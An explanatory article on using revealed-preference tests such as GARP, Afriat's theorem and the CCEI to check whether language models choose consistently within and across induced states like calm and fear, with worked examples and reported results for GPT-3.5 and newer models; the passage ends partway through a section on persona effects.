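# Testing whether language models choose consistently within and across induced states

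## What a revealed-preference test measures

Revealed-preference analysis, a method from economics, infers what a chooser wants from what it picks over the available alternatives. Economists have applied it to household spending records, to adults and children in laboratories, and to monkeys, rats and pigeons. It reached language models when Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between pairs of goods. The central test checks whether a set of choices could have come from maximizing a single utility function, a rule that gives every option a number, higher for better options. Economists call finding such a function rationalizing the choices.

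An experimenter can also put the model into a state before it chooses, such as fear, anger, an assigned role, or a deployment context. They can prime the model by placing text in the prompt, such as a persona or a frightening scene, or steer it by adding a vector to its hidden activations, the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and writing an answer. This gives the experimenter a set of choices for each state, and they can test each set for consistency on its own or test all the sets together.

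Suppose a model has 10 to spend on two goods. It makes two purchases after a passage that primes calm and two after a passage that primes fear. In the table, prices (1, 2) mean that the first good costs 1 per unit and the second costs 2. A bundle (2, 4) contains 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second.

| State | Prices | Bundle chosen | Its cost at prices (1, 2) | Its cost at prices (2, 1) |
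|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| Calm | (2, 1) | (1, 8) | 17 | 10 |
| Fear | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 8 | 10 |
| Fear | (1, 2) | (8, 1) | 10 | 17 |

The model spends its full budget of 10 each time. At both sets of prices, it spends 8 on the second good when calm and 8 on the first when afraid. A revealed-preference test checks whether one utility function could explain all four purchases.

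### What a choice reveals

All the bundles that cost exactly 10 at given prices form a budget line. When the calm model buys (1, 8) at prices (2, 1), it passes over (2, 4), which would have cost 8. If more is better, a model that maximizes utility must strictly prefer (1, 8) to (2, 4), because it could have bought (2, 4) and spent the remaining 2 on more goods. This is called a strict direct revealed preference. If the two bundles cost the same, the preference is weak, meaning that the chosen bundle is at least as good as the other.

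Choices can also reveal preferences indirectly. If one choice reveals x to be at least as good as y, and another reveals y to be at least as good as z, then x must be at least as good as z, even if no budget offered both. *Cardinal Revealed Preference, Price-Dependent Utility, and Consistent Binary Choice* (Aguiar and Serrano, 2018) defines the full revealed-preference relation as every pair of options linked by a chain of direct comparisons.

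The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) is violated when a chain of revealed preferences, of any length, leads from a bundle x to a bundle y, but the model chose y when x was strictly cheaper. The chain implies that x is at least as good as y, while the choice of y implies that y is strictly better than x, so no assignment of utilities to the bundles can satisfy both.

The calm choices pass. Buying (1, 8) reveals a preference for it over (2, 4), and no choice reveals the opposite preference, since (1, 8) would have cost 17 when the model spent 10 on (2, 4). The fearful choices are the same with the two goods swapped, so they also pass. The pooled choices fail. At prices (1, 2), the calm model spent 10 on (2, 4) when (4, 2) cost 8, and at prices (2, 1), the fearful model spent 10 on (4, 2) when (2, 4) cost 8. A single utility function would have to give each bundle a strictly higher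 utility than the other, which is impossible.

A model can choose differently in two states without violating GARP. At prices (2, 1), the calm model buys (1, 8) and the fearful model buys (4, 2). Both bundles cost the full budget of 10, so on their own the two purchases are compatible with a tie between the bundles, and GARP holds. They do violate the strong axiom, a stricter condition that allows no ties between different bundles on the same budget.

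With two goods it is enough to compare choices two at a time, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, note in their survey. With three or more goods, chains matter. Aguiar and Serrano give a shopper who buys a single unit each time:

- at prices (1, 1, 2), the first good;
- at prices (2, 1, 1), the second good;
- at prices (1, 2, 2), the third good.

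The shopper bought the first good for 1 when the second also cost 1, and bought the second good for 1 when the third also cost 1. So the shopper likes the first good at least as much as the second, and the second at least as much as the third. But the shopper then paid 2 for the third good when the first cost only 1. No two of these purchases conflict, but the three together violate GARP.

### Why the test is exhaustive

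It is easy to see that anyone who maximizes a utility function under which more is better will satisfy GARP. The surprising part is the converse, which Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. His theorem holds that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function rationalizes it. (Concave means, roughly, that extra amounts add less and less.)

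The theorem comes with a recipe for building the function. Give each choice t a utility level u_t and a positive number λ_t, which works as the value of one more unit of money at that choice. For every pair of choices s and t, require that

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of bundle s at t's prices − cost of bundle t at t's prices).

Such numbers exist exactly when GARP holds, and they define a utility function that fits the data. For the calm choices, the inequalities hold with both λs equal to 1, a utility of 0 for (2, 4) and a utility of 3 for (1, 8). The recipe then yields V(x₁, x₂) = the smaller of x₁ + 2x₂ − 10 and 2x₁ + x₂ − 7. No bundle that costs 10 or less at prices (1, 2) has a V above 0, and none that costs 10 or less at prices (2, 1) has a V above 3, so each choice maximizes V within its budget.

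No utility numbers can satisfy the inequalities for the pooled choices. One inequality requires the utility of (2, 4) to be at least 2λ₁ below that of (4, 2), and another requires the utility of (4, 2) to be at least 2λ₂ below that of (2, 4). Since λ₁ and λ₂ are both positive, each bundle would need a lower utility than the other.

The test is exhaustive because GARP, as Dziewulski and colleagues describe it, is the only consequence that utility maximization has for such data. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), which proposes tests of this kind as routine checks on language models, concludes that once a model's choices pass, no further test of the same choices can show that they fall short of this standard of rationality. A checklist of separate biases can't guarantee this, because a model could pass every item and still be irrational in a way that nobody had listed.

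The guarantee has conditions attached, and some of them matter a good deal for experiments on language models.

The test assumes that more is better, at least locally. Without some such assumption, any data would pass, because a utility function that gives every bundle the same number rationalizes every choice. The function must also stay fixed from one budget to the next. If utility can change freely with prices, it can fit any dataset, as Aguiar and Serrano note, citing older work.

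Passing a test also guarantees only that the choices meet the standard being tested. Dziewulski and colleagues consider a buyer of two assets, each of which pays off in one of two equally likely events. At prices (2, 1), the buyer takes one unit of the first asset, although two units of the second would have cost the same and offered the same odds of twice the money. The buyer still passes GARP, because a single choice cannot violate it. A stronger test, which requires utility to rise with better odds of more money, would rule out such choices.

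Finally, the theorem assumes that goods can be divided into any fraction. When goods come only in whole units, a utility maximizer can fail the test. In the survey's example, a buyer takes one unit of the first good at prices (3, 2) and one unit of the second at prices (2, 3), choosing the more expensive good both times. This violates GARP, but the buyer may be indifferent between the goods and have no use for the 1 left over from buying the cheaper one, since it is too little to buy another unit. This objection does not apply to the calm-and-fear example, because a model that took (4, 2) at prices (1, 2) would have had 2 left, enough for another whole unit of the second good. The same reasoning applies to the reverse case.

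Passing the test also does not determine the utility function. The calm choices fit both V and the function x₁^0.2 × x₂^0.8, whose maximizer always spends a fifth of the budget on the first good. V ranks (6, 4) above (1, 8) and the second function ranks them in the reverse order, but the model never had to compare these bundles. Testing more budgets would rule out some candidate functions, but a finite set of choices generally leaves many.

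### How large a violation is

A set of choices either passes or fails GARP, and one inconsistent choice in a hundred can make it fail. Afriat proposed a graded measure in 1973, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) describes as by far the most widely used index of its kind. For a given share e between 0 and 1, the index treats a purchase as revealing a preference only over bundles that cost no more than e times the money spent. Lowering e removes comparisons, which can eliminate the cycles that violate GARP. The CCEI is the largest e at which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP.

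In the pooled example, the two conflicting comparisons each involve a bundle that cost 8 out of a budget of 10. At any e above 0.8, the shrunken budget is more than 8, so both preferences remain strict and contradict each other. At e = 0.8, the shrunken budget is exactly 8, so both preferences become weak and are consistent with a tie between (2, 4) and (4, 2). The CCEI is therefore 0.8 for the pooled data, while it is 1 for each state alone.

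Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects to describing a CCEI of 0.8 as wasting 20% of the budget, as many studies would. He argues that waste presupposes a goal the chooser could have reached for less, and no utility function fits the choices. He prefers to say that the chooser has a cost efficiency of 0.8 under some utility function. In the example, x₁ × x₂ is such a function. All four chosen bundles score 8 on it, which is the highest score a budget of 8 could buy at either set of prices. Under that function, the model overspent by 2 each time. But neither the calm nor the fearful choices maximize it, and there is no reason to think it was the model's objective.

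Echenique's second complaint applies to pooled data because his irrational choosers are people with two selves. Alice and Bob each have the same two preferences, one for spending a tenth of the budget on the first good and one for spending nine tenths on it. Alice acts on the first preference in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Bob is less stable, but both have a CCEI of 0.8. An experimenter who pooled ninety calm choices with ten fearful ones could get the same CCEI as one who pooled fifty of each. In another of his examples, with four goods, each self buys a different pair. Moving both selves from an even split to a nine-to-one split makes their spending patterns differ more, but by his formula the CCEI rises from about 0.42 to 0.48. So a lower pooled CCEI does not reliably mean that the two states make a model's choices differ more.

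*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) introduced another measure, the money pump index, which is the amount of money that someone could extract from a chooser who violates the axioms. In the example, the model paid 20 in total for (2, 4) and (4, 2). A trader who bought each bundle at the other's prices would have paid 16 and could keep the difference of 4, or 20% of the model's spending. This matches the CCEI's shortfall from 1 because the example is symmetric. Echenique's 2021 note has a two-choice case in which the CCEI is again 0.8 but the same calculation gives 35%. In household food purchases, Echenique and colleagues found many violations of the axioms but mostly small amounts to extract, and concluded that the data did not reject rationality.

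A third measure, which *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* credits to Houtman and Maks, is the size of the largest subset of choices that satisfies GARP. In the example it is three out of four, because dropping the calm choice of (2, 4) is enough: GARP allows indifference between the remaining calm choice and the fearful choice from the same budget line. This score makes the data look rather consistent, even though half the choices came from one pattern of spending and half from its opposite.

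When bundles tie in cost, the CCEI can be 1 even though GARP fails. In Aguiar and Serrano's three-good chain, two of the three comparisons involve bundles of exactly equal cost, and any e below 1 removes both comparisons. Andrews shows that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids this problem, provided that each choice depends only on its own budget and uses all of it. The money pump indices also avoid it, because they are positive exactly when GARP fails. However, they can jump when a choice changes only slightly, which makes them awkward as a training signal. For pooled choices, it seems wise to report the GARP result and more than one index.

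### What the test leaves open

A passing score shows that a model's choices are coherent, but not whether the goals behind them are good. Andrews states that a model could satisfy every axiom while maximizing something terrible.

The test also doesn't distinguish selfish choosers from generous ones. Suppose the first good in the example is money the model keeps and the second is money that goes to someone else. The calm model then gives away most of its budget and the fearful model keeps most of it, yet each gets a perfect score within its own state.

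The test also cannot show whether the preference is real, meaning that something inside the model ranks outcomes and drives the choice. A program with the single instruction "spend a fifth of the budget on the first good" would exactly reproduce the choices made in the calm state without comparing any bundles. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, is similarly cautious about the existing experiments. He finds their results sensitive to the prompt, the model version and the domain, and would use them to diagnose a trained system but not as evidence that it has a stable utility function.

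A consistency failure in choices pooled across states also needs careful interpretation, because the classical theory assumes a single agent facing many budgets, and a model in two induced states may not be one. Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether a model's answers in different roles should agree. Pooling calm and fearful choices drops that precaution deliberately, to find out whether they agree.

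There are four main views of what lies behind such choices. The first is that a language model has a single stable preference, a function u(x) of the chosen bundle that holds in every state. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gives this view some support, as it found that several models choose coherently when the content is economic. The second is that the model has one utility function u(x, s) that also depends on the state s, so fear systematically changes what a bundle is worth to it. The third, the drive-switching view, is that context activates one of several separate motives, with no common objective to rank outcomes across contexts. The four choices above do not by themselves favour this view over a state-dependent utility function. The most sceptical view is that models respond to the wording of the prompt and have no preferences for a test to reveal.

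## How to test choices within one state and across several

To compare states, an experimenter gives the model the same budgets in each one, so that a difference in what it buys cannot come from the prices. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose two or more goods and draw a few dozen sets of prices at random, so that many of the budget lines cross.
2. Put the model into one state and present the budgets one at a time, asking how much money it wants to spend on each good.
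3. Present the same budgets in every other state, and in a neutral condition.
4. Compute the CCEI of each state's choices separately.
5. Pool the choices from two states and compute the CCEI again.

Asking for amounts of money rather than numbers of units keeps arithmetic mistakes out of the data. Reusing the budgets creates exact ties, because the calm and fearful choices on one budget cost the same. Exact ties can make the CCEI miss a GARP violation, but these ties are harmless because two bundles chosen from the same budget line are both revealed preferred to the same cheaper bundles. A cycle that steps from one to the other therefore still exists without that step.

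### The baseline for a drop

A lower score for the pooled choices proves nothing by itself. Pooling keeps every comparison within a state and adds new ones between states, so the pooled data can never score above the less consistent of the two parts, and they will often score below it. Castillo and Freer, in *Revealed Differences*, who sort people by their preferences, therefore measure the drop from that lower score. In terms of the CCEI, the drop is

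D = the smaller of the two within-state scores − the pooled score.

Two people count as "revealed different" only if D exceeds a margin for sampling error. In the calm-and-fear example, D is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The CCEI suits this calculation better than the money pump index or the share of choices that satisfy GARP, because pooled data can look more consistent than one of its parts on those two measures.

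The margin matters because D can be positive even when the state has no effect. Suppose the model ignores its state and picks a random point on each budget line. At prices (1, 2) and (2, 1), its two choices violate GARP only if it spends more than two thirds of its money on the more expensive good both times, which has a 1 in 9 chance. Pooling two states puts two choices on each budget. Each budget then has a 5 in 9 chance of containing at least one such choice, so the chance that the pooled data violate GARP is 25 in 81, or 31%, almost three times the chance for either state alone.

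Castillo and Freer prove that some margin always rules out false positives, but its size depends on how inconsistent each person would look over every possible budget, which nobody can observe. With a language model, the experimenter can at least estimate a margin by running each state twice. This gives two baselines, one from pooling two calm batches and one from pooling two fearful batches, each with the same budgets and number of choices as the calm-and-fear pool. The calm-and-fear drop is evidence of a change only to the extent that it exceeds both baselines. Both are needed because fear might make the model more erratic without changing what it prefers, in which case two fearful batches would conflict with each other at least as much as a fearful batch conflicts with a calm one.

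It also helps to vary the wording of the repeated batches. Andrews warns that a model may answer the same formal problem differently when the words or their order change. If two different calm scenes produce as large a drop in consistency as a calm scene and a frightening one, the experimenter has measured sensitivity to text, not an effect of fear. For steering, a natural control is a random vector of the same size as the fear vector.

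### Shuffling the state labels

A permutation test builds its baseline from the data already collected. If the state makes no difference, the labels "calm" and "fear" on the two choices from one budget are interchangeable. The experimenter randomly swaps or keeps the labels for each budget, recomputes the two within-state scores, and repeats this a few thousand times. The pooled score stays the same because the pool contains the same choices whatever their labels. If the real labels separate two consistent patterns, swapping mixes the patterns and the within-state scores fall. The p-value is the share of labellings, including the real one, for which the lower of the two within-state scores is at least as high as it is under the real labelling.

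With the four choices in the example, both real scores are 1. Swapping the labels at one budget puts the two conflicting purchases, (2, 4) and (4, 2), in the same set, and that set's score falls to 0.8. Swapping them at both budgets only exchanges the names of the states, so both scores stay at 1. Two of the four possible labellings, including the real one, therefore give the real scores, and the p-value is 0.5, which is too high to count as evidence. Ten budgets allow 1,024 labellings, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002.

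The permutation test checks whether the labels separate choices that conflict, so it can miss a real shift in spending. If no two choices conflict, every labelling scores 1, even when the model buys quite different bundles in the fearful state. The experimenter should therefore also compare spending on each budget directly to see whether the state changed the choices.

In economics, Seror (2026) runs a similar test on households in *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, to see whether traits such as family size are associated with differences in preference. The method draws a few purchases from each household and takes the households in random order. It puts each household into the first group whose pooled purchases still satisfy GARP once that household's are added, and starts a new group if there is none. Seror repeats this many times and measures the similarity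 of two households as the share of repetitions in which they land in the same group. The test statistic is the average similarity of pairs that share a trait minus that of pairs that do not. Seror then shuffles the trait among households, keeping the similarities fixed, to see how often chance produces a gap at least as large.

In simulations with 100 consumers, this permutation test had a 5.5% false positive rate at the 5% significance level. It detected the link between a trait and its associated preference in 35.5% of runs when 60% of the consumers with the trait had the preference, and in every run when 80% did.

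To use this on a language model, an experimenter could treat each batch of calls as a household and the induced state as its trait. This needs many batches per state, but it handles more than two states at once and catches conflicts that involve several batches. Such conflicts can matter a lot. In Seror's grocery data from 480 households, two households' sampled purchases were compatible 99% of the time, but two households landed in the same group only 37% of the time when Seror sorted the whole population. Seror advises against interpreting the similarity of any single pair, because it depends heavily on the sorting rule, but the broad pattern held across rules.

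### Sorting choices into preference types

An experimenter can also ignore the state labels at first and find how many utility functions are needed to explain the choices. Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, look for the smallest number of groups such that a single utility function rationalizes all the choices in each group. For a language model, the experimenter would group the pooled choices this way and then check whether the groups match the states.

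*What Types are There?* (Cosaert, 2019) shows that when conflicts come in pairs, finding the fewest types is the same problem as colouring a map. Each choice is a dot, a line joins any two choices that conflict, and joined dots must have different colours. The smallest number of colours needed is the smallest number of types. In the calm-and-fear example, the only line is between (2, 4) and (4, 2), so two colours are enough. The other two dots can take either colour, so there are four ways to split the choices into two types. Only one of them puts both calm choices together and both fearful choices together. An experimenter who found that split and reported a match with the states would be picking one of four splits that fit the choices equally well.

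The smallest number of types needed to explain a set of choices can be too low. Castillo and Freer had data on 1,182 Dutch people, each of whom made 25 choices. When they treated all 29,550 choices as if each came from a different person, 11 types were enough to explain them. But almost 40% of the people had a CCEI below 0.9 on their own choices, so the 11 types must include many budgets on which choices could hardly violate GARP. When Castillo and Freer used their own method, which compares whole people, they needed 131 types.

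It can also be too high, because one careless choice may require a utility function of its own. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, takes this up with Crawford and Pendakur's data on the milk purchases of 500 Danish households. Five utility functions explain every purchase, but the fifth accounts for only eight of the 500, and Liang reads it as noise. The proposed remedy is to minimize

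number of utility functions + λ × number of unexplained choices,

so that another function counts only if it explains at least 1/λ choices that would otherwise be errors. With that threshold at ten choices, the fifth function drops out. Liang proves that a suitable λ recovers the true number of preferences given enough data, provided that errors are rare and the preferences lead to sufficiently different choices. The analyst still has to pick λ, and the right value depends on the error rate.

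Even when a model makes no errors, an analyst can miss some of its preferences. In an example adapted from Liang, the calm model ranks three options A, B, C, the fearful model ranks them A, C, B, and the angry model ranks them C, B, A. Every single choice these rankings produce fits either A, B, C or C, B, A, so an analyst who sorts choices individually finds only two rankings. Liang's analyst does not know which context produced each choice, but an experimenter who induced the states does, and can sort all the choices from one state together. The fearful model's choices then require a third ranking, because it chooses A over C and C over B, and neither of the other two rankings allows both.

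Sorting batches of choices seems better than sorting single choices, as long as each batch is close to consistent on its own. If the resulting groups match the states, the choices depend on the state. If the groups match the order in which the prompt listed the goods, or which of two calm scenes the model read, the choices depend on the wording.

### Budgets that can expose a change

A pooled CCEI of 1 means little if choices on the budgets could not have conflicted. When two budget lines do not cross, no pair of choices on them can violate GARP, however much the model's preferences changed in between. The usual check, which Bronars proposed in 1987, is to generate many sets of random choices on the same budgets and count how many violate GARP. With the two budgets in the example, only 1 in 9 do, so random choices pass 89% of the time. Beatty and Crawford's measure of predictive success subtracts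 the pass rate of random choices from the pass rate of real ones, so a model that always passed on these two budgets would score 0.11 out of a possible 1.

Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, object that the Bronars figure depends on how the analyst generates random choices, which may look nothing like the chooser's own. In their test, the analyst takes the ratio in which the chooser actually bought the goods on each budget, shuffles these ratios among the budgets, and adjusts the quantities so that each bundle uses up its new budget. If the real CCEI is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the analyst rejects random choice. Each dataset therefore gets its own threshold, whereas the literature otherwise relies on fixed cut-offs of 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. The economist Hal Varian, who suggested 0.95, admitted that he chose it mainly for sentimental reasons.

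A test that compares states must rule out random choice and also detect a switch from one orderly preference to another, which may be modest. Suppose the model always spends 40% of its money on the first good when calm and 60% when afraid. At prices (1, 2) and (2, 1), a GARP violation would require spending more than two thirds on the more expensive good both times. The model never spends that much, so the pooled choices satisfy GARP and the change stays hidden. At prices (1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1), the threshold falls to about 55%, and the pooled choices violate GARP with a CCEI of 0.98. Similar prices can reveal small changes of preference, but the drop in CCEI is also small, and the choices would still pass as consistent under the usual cut-offs of 0.90 and 0.95.

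Seror's simulations also support this. One design used two types of consumers, one spending 20% of its money on the first good and the other 80%, and a trait that only weakly predicted a consumer's type. When each consumer made at least ten purchases per draw, the contrast was about three times as large with a narrow range of prices as with a wide one.

The number of choices matters even more. These spending shares match those of the calm and fearful model in the running example. With one random purchase from each type, fewer than 9% of pairs violated GARP. In a version with five types, consumers with the same preference were only 1.07 times as similar as those with different preferences when each contributed one purchase, but over 500 times as similar when each contributed 25. Language models can easily supply hundreds of choices, so weak power is largely avoidable. Andrews also recommends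 using more than two goods, since the early tests on GPT-3.5 used only two goods and relatively few budgets.

Before running the experiment, it is worth simulating the smallest change in preference that would matter and counting how often the planned budgets detect it. Otherwise, if the experiment finds no change, nobody can tell whether the preference was stable or the test was too weak.

### Rules that pass without effort

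Some rules satisfy GARP perfectly on any set of budgets while requiring no judgement about the goods:

| Rule | A utility function it maximizes |
|---|---|
| Split the money equally | x₁ × x₂ |
| Buy equal amounts of each good | the smaller of x₁ and x₂ |
| Spend everything on the cheaper good | x₁ + x₂ |
| Spend everything on the first good | x₁ |

When the two goods are assets that pay out in different events, buying equal amounts is the safe option because it pays the same whichever event occurs. A model that always chooses this option scores 1 in every state and on the pooled data. So does a model that splits its points equally because an equal split is an easy answer. An experimenter who looked only at the scores would conclude that both have a stable preference.

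Simple rules can also produce what looks like a dramatic change. Suppose the model spends its whole budget on the first good when calm and on the second when afraid. Choices within each state score 1, but at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1) the pooled CCEI falls to 0.5, compared with 0.8 in the original example. A deep shift in motive could produce these scores, but so could a prompt that drew the model's attention to a different item in a list.

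More demanding consistency tests don't reliably detect simple choice rules. Cherchye and colleagues shuffle the purchase ratios, which exposes the rule of buying equal amounts because its ratios are all the same and shuffling changes nothing. Shuffling doesn't expose the rule of splitting money equally, because its ratios change with prices. Andrews also discusses a stricter condition for choices under uncertainty, which requires one fixed set of beliefs and one fixed utility function, but both rules satisfy it.

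Looking at the choices themselves is more useful. Plotting spending shares against relative prices makes a fixed rule immediately visible. Reversing the order of the goods in the prompt shows whether a model that chose the first good preferred the good itself or its position. Very unequal prices also help, because a model that buys equal amounts of both goods must then give up a lot of the cheap one for a little of the expensive one. A model that keeps buying equal amounts at those prices may still have a preference that fits the rule, but a model that abandons the rule gives better evidence that it is weighing the goods.

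### Noise in the model's answers

A language model usually picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. At temperature zero, repeated calls give nearly identical answers, so the data look consistent but don't show how close the model was to answering differently. At higher temperatures, a model with a steady tendency will sometimes answer against it, and one such answer can violate GARP.

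Budgets with similar prices can detect small changes of preference, but they are also the most easily affected by noise. If a model would split its spending equally without noise, but spends 55% on the more expensive good at both (1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1), it violates GARP, with a CCEI of 0.998. This sensitivity to noise is another reason to compare the drop with a same-state baseline.

Repeating each budget several times in each state measures the noise directly. Averaging the repeated answers reduces the noise, and the average bundle still lies on the budget line. But averaging can also produce an apparent preference that none of the answers show. If half the calls at prices (1, 2) buy (10, 0) and the other half buy (0, 5), the average is (5, 2.5), which splits spending equally between the two goods. If the answers divided this way on every budget, the averages would score as perfectly consistent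 even though they combine two opposite patterns. The experimenter should look at the spread of answers before averaging.

Each call should normally start in a fresh context that contains the state induction and a single budget. In one long conversation, the model can read its earlier answers and keep to them, which raises its consistency for reasons unrelated to preference. The effect of a frightening passage may also fade as the conversation grows. Separate calls also better satisfy the assumption behind Andrews's guarantee about the CCEI that each choice depends only on its own budget. In a study of long conversations, the permutation test should move whole conversations between states, because the choices within a conversation are not independent.

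Older statistical tests treat inconsistent choices as those of a true utility maximizer plus error. Cherchye and colleagues note that the analyst must know or guess the size of that error to use these tests. Repeated calls to the model would give an estimate, but the tests also assume normally distributed errors, which would fit badly if the model tends to answer in round numbers.

Random-utility tests check whether the frequencies of choices across budgets could have arisen if each choice maximized a utility function drawn anew from a fixed probability distribution. They therefore allow more than one correct answer. Kitamura and Stoye developed such a test for populations of consumers, and repeated calls to one model can serve as the population.

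The experimenter has to run this test within each state and then compare choice frequencies across states at each budget. A fixed random-utility model that ignores the state predicts the same frequencies in every state, apart from sampling error. Pooling the states before running the test would hide the effect of the state. If half the calls come from a consistent calm pattern and half from a consistent fearful one, the pooled data pass the test because they fit a random-utility model that draws the calm utility function half the time and the fearful one the other half.

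### Consistency as a penalty

Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* proposes using these tests for training as well as evaluation. A pass-or-fail result makes a poor training signal because it doesn't show whether a small change in the answers brought the model closer to passing. Andrews therefore uses 1 − CCEI as a penalty, which changes gradually as the choices change. The penalty is 0.2 for the pooled example. A program can find the CCEI by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, with one GARP check at each step.

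The program can generate the budgets and score the responses, so no human has to label the right answers. Andrews suggests that a second model could search for budgets on which the first is likely to make contradictory choices. The procedure can also present one budget in several wordings and pool the answers, so contradictions between paraphrases add to the penalty. Pooling treats sensitivity to wording as a fault to remove, but an experimenter studying induced states has to measure it separately.

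Andrews would fix one role for each training batch, so the penalty would discourage inconsistency within a role but not directly penalize contradictions between roles. Computing the penalty on choices pooled across states would instead push the model to choose as if its state did not matter. A model trained Andrews's way could score close to 1 in every state and still contradict itself between states, and its training alone would be enough to explain the high scores.

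## The view that a model has one stable set of preferences

Prompting a model into a calm or fearful state doesn't change its weights, the numbers set during training. On the stable-preference view, it doesn't change the model's preferences either, because training gives the model a single function u(x) that ranks outcomes. An induced state may change the tone of the model's answers or make them noisier, but the model prefers the same bundle of any two in both states.

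The case for one stable set of preferences rests mainly on experiments. Several models score close to 1 on consistency tests, they keep those scores when they play different personas, and more capable models contradict themselves less often. A single stable set is also the simplest explanation of such scores, since the rival views require either preferences that change with the state or several separate motives. A model's fixed weights do not prove that its preferences are stable, because the same weights produce English or French depending on the prompt.

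But a high score in one condition is weak evidence of how the model will choose in another. In the running example, the calm and fearful choices each scored 1 but conflicted with each other. So for each experiment, it matters whether anyone changed the model's state.

### GPT-3.5 and the first budget experiments

The evidence begins with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023. Chen and colleagues told it to act as a human decision maker and gave it 100 points to divide between two goods, 25 times over, at randomly drawn prices. They computed one CCEI from each set of 25 answers. The goods came from four domains:

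- risk: two assets with equal chances of being the one that pays out;
- time: money today and a cheque to cash in a month;
- social: money for the model and money for a randomly matched stranger;
- food: meat and tomatoes.

Chen and colleagues ran each domain 100 times, which gave 10,000 decisions, and ran a parallel experiment on 347 people from a representative US sample. They then tested the model with two other versions of the questions. In one version they quoted prices as points per unit instead of units per point, and in the other they offered 11 bundles from the budget line instead of a free choice.

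| Domain | Runs out of 100 that satisfied GARP | Mean CCEI, GPT-3.5 | Mean CCEI, people | GPT-3.5, prices as points per unit | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 89 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 81 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 92 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the original wording, GPT-3.5 scored above the human average in every domain. Luck cannot explain this, since 99.9% of simulated choosers who picked at random on these budgets violated GARP. Scores at temperatures of 0.5 and 1 were close to those at 0, although Chen and colleagues had to exclude 4.7% and 9.8% of the responses, respectively, as invalid.

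Chen and colleagues also tested a mild form of induced state by changing the opening instruction so that the model acted as a man or a woman, a young child or an elderly person, someone with an elementary school or a college education, or an Asian or African American decision maker. Neither the CCEI nor the fitted preferences changed with these personas. The result for fitted preferences matters more here, because if two personas have matching utility functions, their pooled choices should be almost as consistent as either set alone.

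Chen and colleagues did not pool the choices, and a demographic label is very different from fear. They suggest that efforts to align models with human ethics may have suppressed the model's response to demographic information. If so, the result would not apply to other kinds of state.

The fitted functions suggest another reason for the stability. Chen and colleagues fitted functions that rank bundles by

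αx₁^ρ + (1 − α)x₂^ρ,

where α is the weight on the first good (or, for the risky assets, on the better outcome) and a higher ρ means that the chooser swaps one good for the other more readily. For GPT-3.5, α came out between 0.501 and 0.512 in all four domains, and ρ between 0.466 and 0.520. For people, α ranged from 0.513 to 0.735 and ρ from 0.330 to 0.981.

With both numbers at exactly one half, the function ranks bundles by √x₁ + √x₂. Maximizing it means dividing the points in proportion to what a point earns for each recipient. If a point earns 0.8 dollars for the model and 0.2 dollars for the stranger, a model that maximizes the function keeps 80 points and gives away 20. Chen and colleagues print a sample answer in which GPT-3.5 chose exactly that split at those rates. It chose a 75–25 split when the same rates applied to money today and money next month.

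GPT-3.5 made similar choices whether the decision involved strangers, delays or tomatoes. This could reflect one very general preference, or a rule for dividing points that, like other simple rules, passes GARP without any judgement about the goods. Chen and colleagues checked that the model bought relatively less of a good as its relative price rose, but a proportional split passes that check perfectly. A rule that doesn't depend on the goods probably wouldn't depend on the chooser's age or sex either.

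The changes in format reduced consistency far more than the personas did. Quoting prices the other way round did not change any budget, but the mean CCEI in the social domain fell from 0.997 to 0.698. Human scores also fell under both format changes, but by less. A defender of the stable view could reply that GPT-3.5 had a preference but lacked the skill to act on it in an unfamiliar format. If so, stronger models should do better.

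### Newer models and assigned personas

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Yao and colleagues repeated the risk and social tasks on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.994 in both domains. Their scores stayed at or above that level when the budgets came as multiple-choice questions, and when all 25 came in a single prompt.

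The smaller models started at 0.953 or higher, but their scores fell under both changes. Qwen had the largest drop, from 0.980 to 0.739 in the risk domain, when it answered all 25 questions at once. The multiple-choice format that had been a problem for GPT-3.5 was no longer one for the larger models. The main comparisons did not include the change in how prices were quoted.

In their main experiments, both teams asked the 25 questions in one running conversation, which may have raised the scores.

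Wang, Yao and colleagues also tested a wider range of roles, adding six occupations, each with a description of its tasks, to the same eight demographic labels. They compared each persona with the neutral condition for four models in two domains, making 112 comparisons. CCEI did not change significantly in any of them.

The same personas did change what the models chose in a second set of tasks. These came from four games that economists use to measure preferences:

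- In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say.
- In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, and then both get nothing.
- In the public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a common pot.
- In the bomb risk game, a player opens boxes for money, one of which hides a bomb that destroys the winnings.

The models made five decisions in all, including one for each role in the ultimatum game. About 36% of the comparisons between a persona and the neutral condition showed a significant shift. Occupations led to shifts more often than demographic labels did (48% against 26%). Shifts were most common when the model set the lowest offer it would accept in the ultimatum game (52%) and least common in the public goods game (12.5%).

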